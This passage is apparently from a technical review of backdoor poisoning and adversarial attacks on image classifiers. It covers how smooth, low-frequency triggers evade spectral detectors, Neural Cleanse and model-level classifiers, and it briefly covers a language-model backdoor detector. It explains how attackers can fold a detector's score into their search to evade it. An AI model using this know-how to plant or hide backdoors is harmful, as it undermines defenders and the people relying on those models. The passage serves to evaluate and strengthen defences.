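They attribute the difference to the detector's internal representations, in which images with the optimised trigger lay closer to clean images than images with any of the simpler filtered patterns did. A boundary tight enough to separate the optimised trigger from clean images would therefore also catch the simpler patterns.

This is reasonable, but it shows generalisation only from a hard trigger to easier ones. A more useful test would use a second optimised trigger, computed from another network or with another filter.

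The tuned detector cut the smooth trigger's success rate from 97.25% to 19.72%, so it stopped about 80% of the attacks that would have worked. If the 82.49% accuracy comes from a balanced test like the others, tuning raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to roughly 15%. At that rate, if 1% of images contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 20 would be correct. On GTSRB, tuning raised detection of the smooth trigger to 85.53% and reduced the attack's success rate to 13.27%, with a false-positive rate of about 13%.

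Also filtering the training set reduced the success rate only slightly, from 19.72% to 18.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.27% to 13.03% on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning means 5,000 images, so a detector that finds 80% of them leaves about 1,000. These were evidently enough to plant the backdoor, and they carried the trigger in a form that the detector would also miss at inference.

### Retests by other researchers

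Gao and colleagues tested the method of Zeng and colleagues on five triggers:

| Trigger | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.72% |
| Blend | 96.41% |
| WaNet | 68.95% |
| FIBA | 58.20% |
| DUBA | 49.96% |

The first two rates are close to the original ones. FIBA alters low-frequency amplitudes, and its low rate fits the expectation that low-frequency triggers are harder to detect. But DUBA, the trigger designed by Gao and colleagues, had the lowest rate even though it inserts fine detail. That detail is faint, so a rough trigger can also go undetected if it is weak. WaNet's changes are also fairly rough, but it warps the image, and none of the five alterations used in training resembles a warp.

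Gao and colleagues conclude that DUBA evades the detector because the detection rate is below 50%. This does not follow without the false-positive rate, which they do not report. A detector that catches 50% of attacks is useless if it also flags 50% of clean images, but still useful if it flags only 2% of them.

*3S-Attack* (2025), which describes a trigger meant to be hidden in an image's pixels, spectrum and meaning, also found that the detector works well on some triggers and poorly on others. It attributes the failures to differences between the triggers' spectra and those of the artificial alterations used in training.

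### Average spectra are weak evidence

Researchers often claim that low-frequency triggers evade frequency inspection without testing them against a detector. Qiao and colleagues compared the average spectra of 10,000 clean and triggered images and found them very similar, whereas the spectra of other attacks had visible spikes or shifts. Liu and colleagues show averaged spectra for the *LADDER* trigger with no visible anomaly. Neither paper gives a detection rate for this test.

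A consistent difference may not be visible in a heat map. *LADDER*'s trigger adds the same values to nine DCT coefficients of every CIFAR-10 image, three in each colour channel. The trigger's total L2 norm is 0.32, so each coefficient changes by about 0.11 if the energy is split evenly. A rough calculation assuming a 1/f² spectrum gives a standard deviation between images of about 0.34 for a coefficient at about 4 cycles per image. The trigger shifts such a coefficient by about a third of a standard deviation, which is hard to detect in a single image. In an average over 1,000 images, however, the shift is about ten times the standard error.

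A defender with many suspect images and enough clean ones for comparison might therefore detect such a trigger by averaging the signed coefficients. This would suit a training set, where the poisoned images usually share a label. It wouldn't help the defender judge a single image at inference. An attacker could also weaken the signal by varying the trigger from image to image.

### Ranking whole models

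Another approach inspects the model instead of its inputs. Meta Neural Analysis trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to predict whether a new model has a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tested it on models with the smooth trigger and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

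The paper reports an AUC of 0.0776 and presents it as a failure of the defence. The defence did fail in practice, because it ranked the backdoored model as safer than the clean one in about 92% of pairs. But an AUC this far below 0.5 also shows that the scores separated the two groups, and reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.922.

A defender could not simply reverse every score, because the original ranking was designed for other triggers. It would be more useful to find out whether the scores reflected the smooth trigger or some unrelated difference in how the clean and backdoored models were trained.

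After Zeng and colleagues included smooth triggers in the method's training, its AUC rose from 0.0776 to 0.694. This corrected the direction of the ranking, but the separation was modest and weaker than the AUC of 0.922 obtained by reversing the original ranking. Accuracy was 42.85%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test, possibly because the threshold was badly placed. Zeng and colleagues call this a small case study, and it isn't enough to establish how well the upgraded method works.

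### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to recover a trigger from the model. For each label, it searches for a pattern and a mask that together make the model assign that label to clean images, with a penalty on the mask's total size. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target. The method expresses this difference in size as an anomaly index and flags the model if the index exceeds 2.

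The penalty favours small patches. On a 32 × 32 image, a solid 3 × 3 patch has a total mask of 9, while a pattern covering the whole image at 5% opacity has a total of 51. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes reconstruction methods ineffective against smooth triggers. Qiao and colleagues and *LADDER* both report that their low-frequency triggers stayed below the threshold on all five datasets they tested.

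These triggers seem to evade detection because they are faint and spread out, not because they are smooth. Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their checkerboard trigger, the roughest pattern possible, and its anomaly index was only 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried DeBackdoor, which searches for triggers without using gradients. The triggers it found for the true target label succeeded on only 7% and 0.6% of images, so it classified both models as clean.

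Neural Cleanse can still detect a trigger that is spread across the image. Gao and colleagues measured an anomaly index of 3.26 for the blended trigger, which covers the whole image, compared with 4.28 for BadNets and 0.76 for a clean model. Neural Cleanse also flagged the trigger from *3S-Attack* on GTSRB. The method can detect a backdoor without recovering the real trigger if some smaller pattern also activates the backdoor.

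The results for WaNet are less clear. Gao and colleagues measured an index of 2.32, just above the threshold, but *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes pixel-space reconstruction as weak on WaNet. A result this close to the threshold could easily change with the model or settings.

### Detecting adversarial perturbations from the spectrum

An adversarial perturbation gives a spectral detector less information than a backdoor trigger usually does. The attacker computes a new pattern for each image, so a defender cannot learn a single pattern or reveal it by averaging over a batch. The detector can rely only on a general difference between the spectra of perturbed and clean images.

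A rough calculation for a 224-pixel photograph with a 1/f² spectrum and a standard deviation of 60 grey levels shows how small this difference can be. Noise-like changes of ±8 grey levels raise the photograph's energy in the top octave of frequencies by about 9%. A smooth perturbation with the same energy, confined to frequencies up to 14 cycles per image, raises the energy in that range by about 3%. Photographs differ from one another by far more than either amount, so total energy in one band is a poor test. A detector can find noise more reliably by looking in flat areas or comparing neighbouring frequency bands, but a smooth pattern resembles ordinary shading in both respects.

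The gradient-based detector described in the section on measuring roughness, for example, responded to ordinary attacks but hardly at all to a low-frequency wave. But the wave was not computed to fool a model, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would miss a successful smooth attack.

A spectral detector can also fail when the attacker isn't trying to evade it. PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained network have a more natural spectrum, as noted earlier, so a detector developed on attacks against an ordinary network may do badly when it protects a robust one. An attacker who knows the detector can also add its statistic to the loss to evade it, much as existing attacks add a roughness penalty.

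### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly rely on how the model responds to an image, not on the image's spectrum. A smooth trigger has no built-in advantage against these detectors, but they still need to be tested on smooth triggers.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters and record how the loss changes on a suspect image and on trusted images. For a clean image, the changes should correlate with those for trusted images of at least one class. A triggered image depends on a different mechanism, so the correlation should be weaker.

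The method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven backdoor attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The rating is higher when a defence reduces attack success more and loses less clean accuracy. One of the seven attacks is low-frequency, but the average does not show how the method did on that one. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the method can detect adversarial images. If so, it could be an alternative to spectral detection, though they have not shown that it works on smooth perturbations.

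Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, look for poisoned images in a training set. They train a model on the suspect data and extract its internal features for each image. They then approximate each image's features with a weighted average of the features of trusted images with the same label, and subtract that average. If the remainders for many images in a class point in the same direction, the method flags those images.

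With 30 trusted images per class, *SCR* reports average detection rates above 99.5% and false-positive rates below 2% on each of three datasets. Removing the flagged images and retraining left the average attack success rate below 1%. The study also includes an attack designed against the method.

None of the paper's twelve attacks uses an optimised smooth trigger. The closest is SIG, whose trigger is a sine wave. The paper tested SIG only on CIFAR-10 because the attack did not reach the required 80% success rate on the other two datasets.

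Other results for SIG are much less favourable. *RPP* (2026) compares eight earlier detectors on ten attacks. Their detection rates averaged 93% for BadNets and 82% for SIG, and their false-positive rates averaged 11% for BadNets and 18% for SIG. This gap is not clear evidence about smoothness, because SIG also keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, which can make them harder to find. With 1% of images poisoned, the eight detectors' precision on SIG would range from about 3% to 9%.

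More of the recent work uses Zeng and colleagues' trigger directly, since BackdoorBench includes it. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) tests it among ten attacks, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a defence applied during training, reuses BackdoorBench's patterns. This makes results easier to compare, but several papers that use the same patterns are not independent tests on several smooth triggers.

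### What a detector's evaluation must include

A test of a detector needs several smooth triggers that were not used to build it or to choose its architecture or threshold. They should come from separate searches with different filters, strengths and source networks, and at least one should be a simple sine wave. Each has to produce a working backdoor, because results on patterns the model ignores don't measure how well the detector finds backdoors. Testing rough triggers of the same L2 norm would show whether a low detection rate is due to smoothness or just faintness.

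The attacker should then search for a trigger that evades the finished detector. The DCT and a neural detector are both differentiable, so a gradient-based search can include the detector's score in its loss. Searches that don't use gradients, such as *LADDER*'s, can include the score as another objective. If the defender tunes the detector on the resulting trigger, the attacker should search again, because a single round of tuning shows only that the detector can learn to detect a trigger it was tuned on.

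Testers should measure the detector's false positive rate on clean images from sources it was not trained on, such as other cameras, resolutions and compression settings, and keep the threshold fixed throughout. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent clean images with no false alarms.

Tests of whole models have the same weakness. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which concerns language models, first reported a false-positive rate from models all trained with the same recipe. When clean models trained at a quarter of that learning rate were included, two of them exceeded the detection threshold. A test for image models should therefore include clean models with different training settings and architectures.

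Simple controls can reveal when a test is too easy. *LoRA as Oracle* points out that if an attacker poisons 20% of a ten-class training set and gives those images the target label, the target class grows to about 28% of the data, so counting labels is enough to identify it.

The report should give the detection rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the precision at the share of triggered images expected in use. If that share is unknown, it should give the precision for 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 10,000 images has a trigger, and a detector finds every trigger but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean images, only 9% of the images it flags would contain a trigger.
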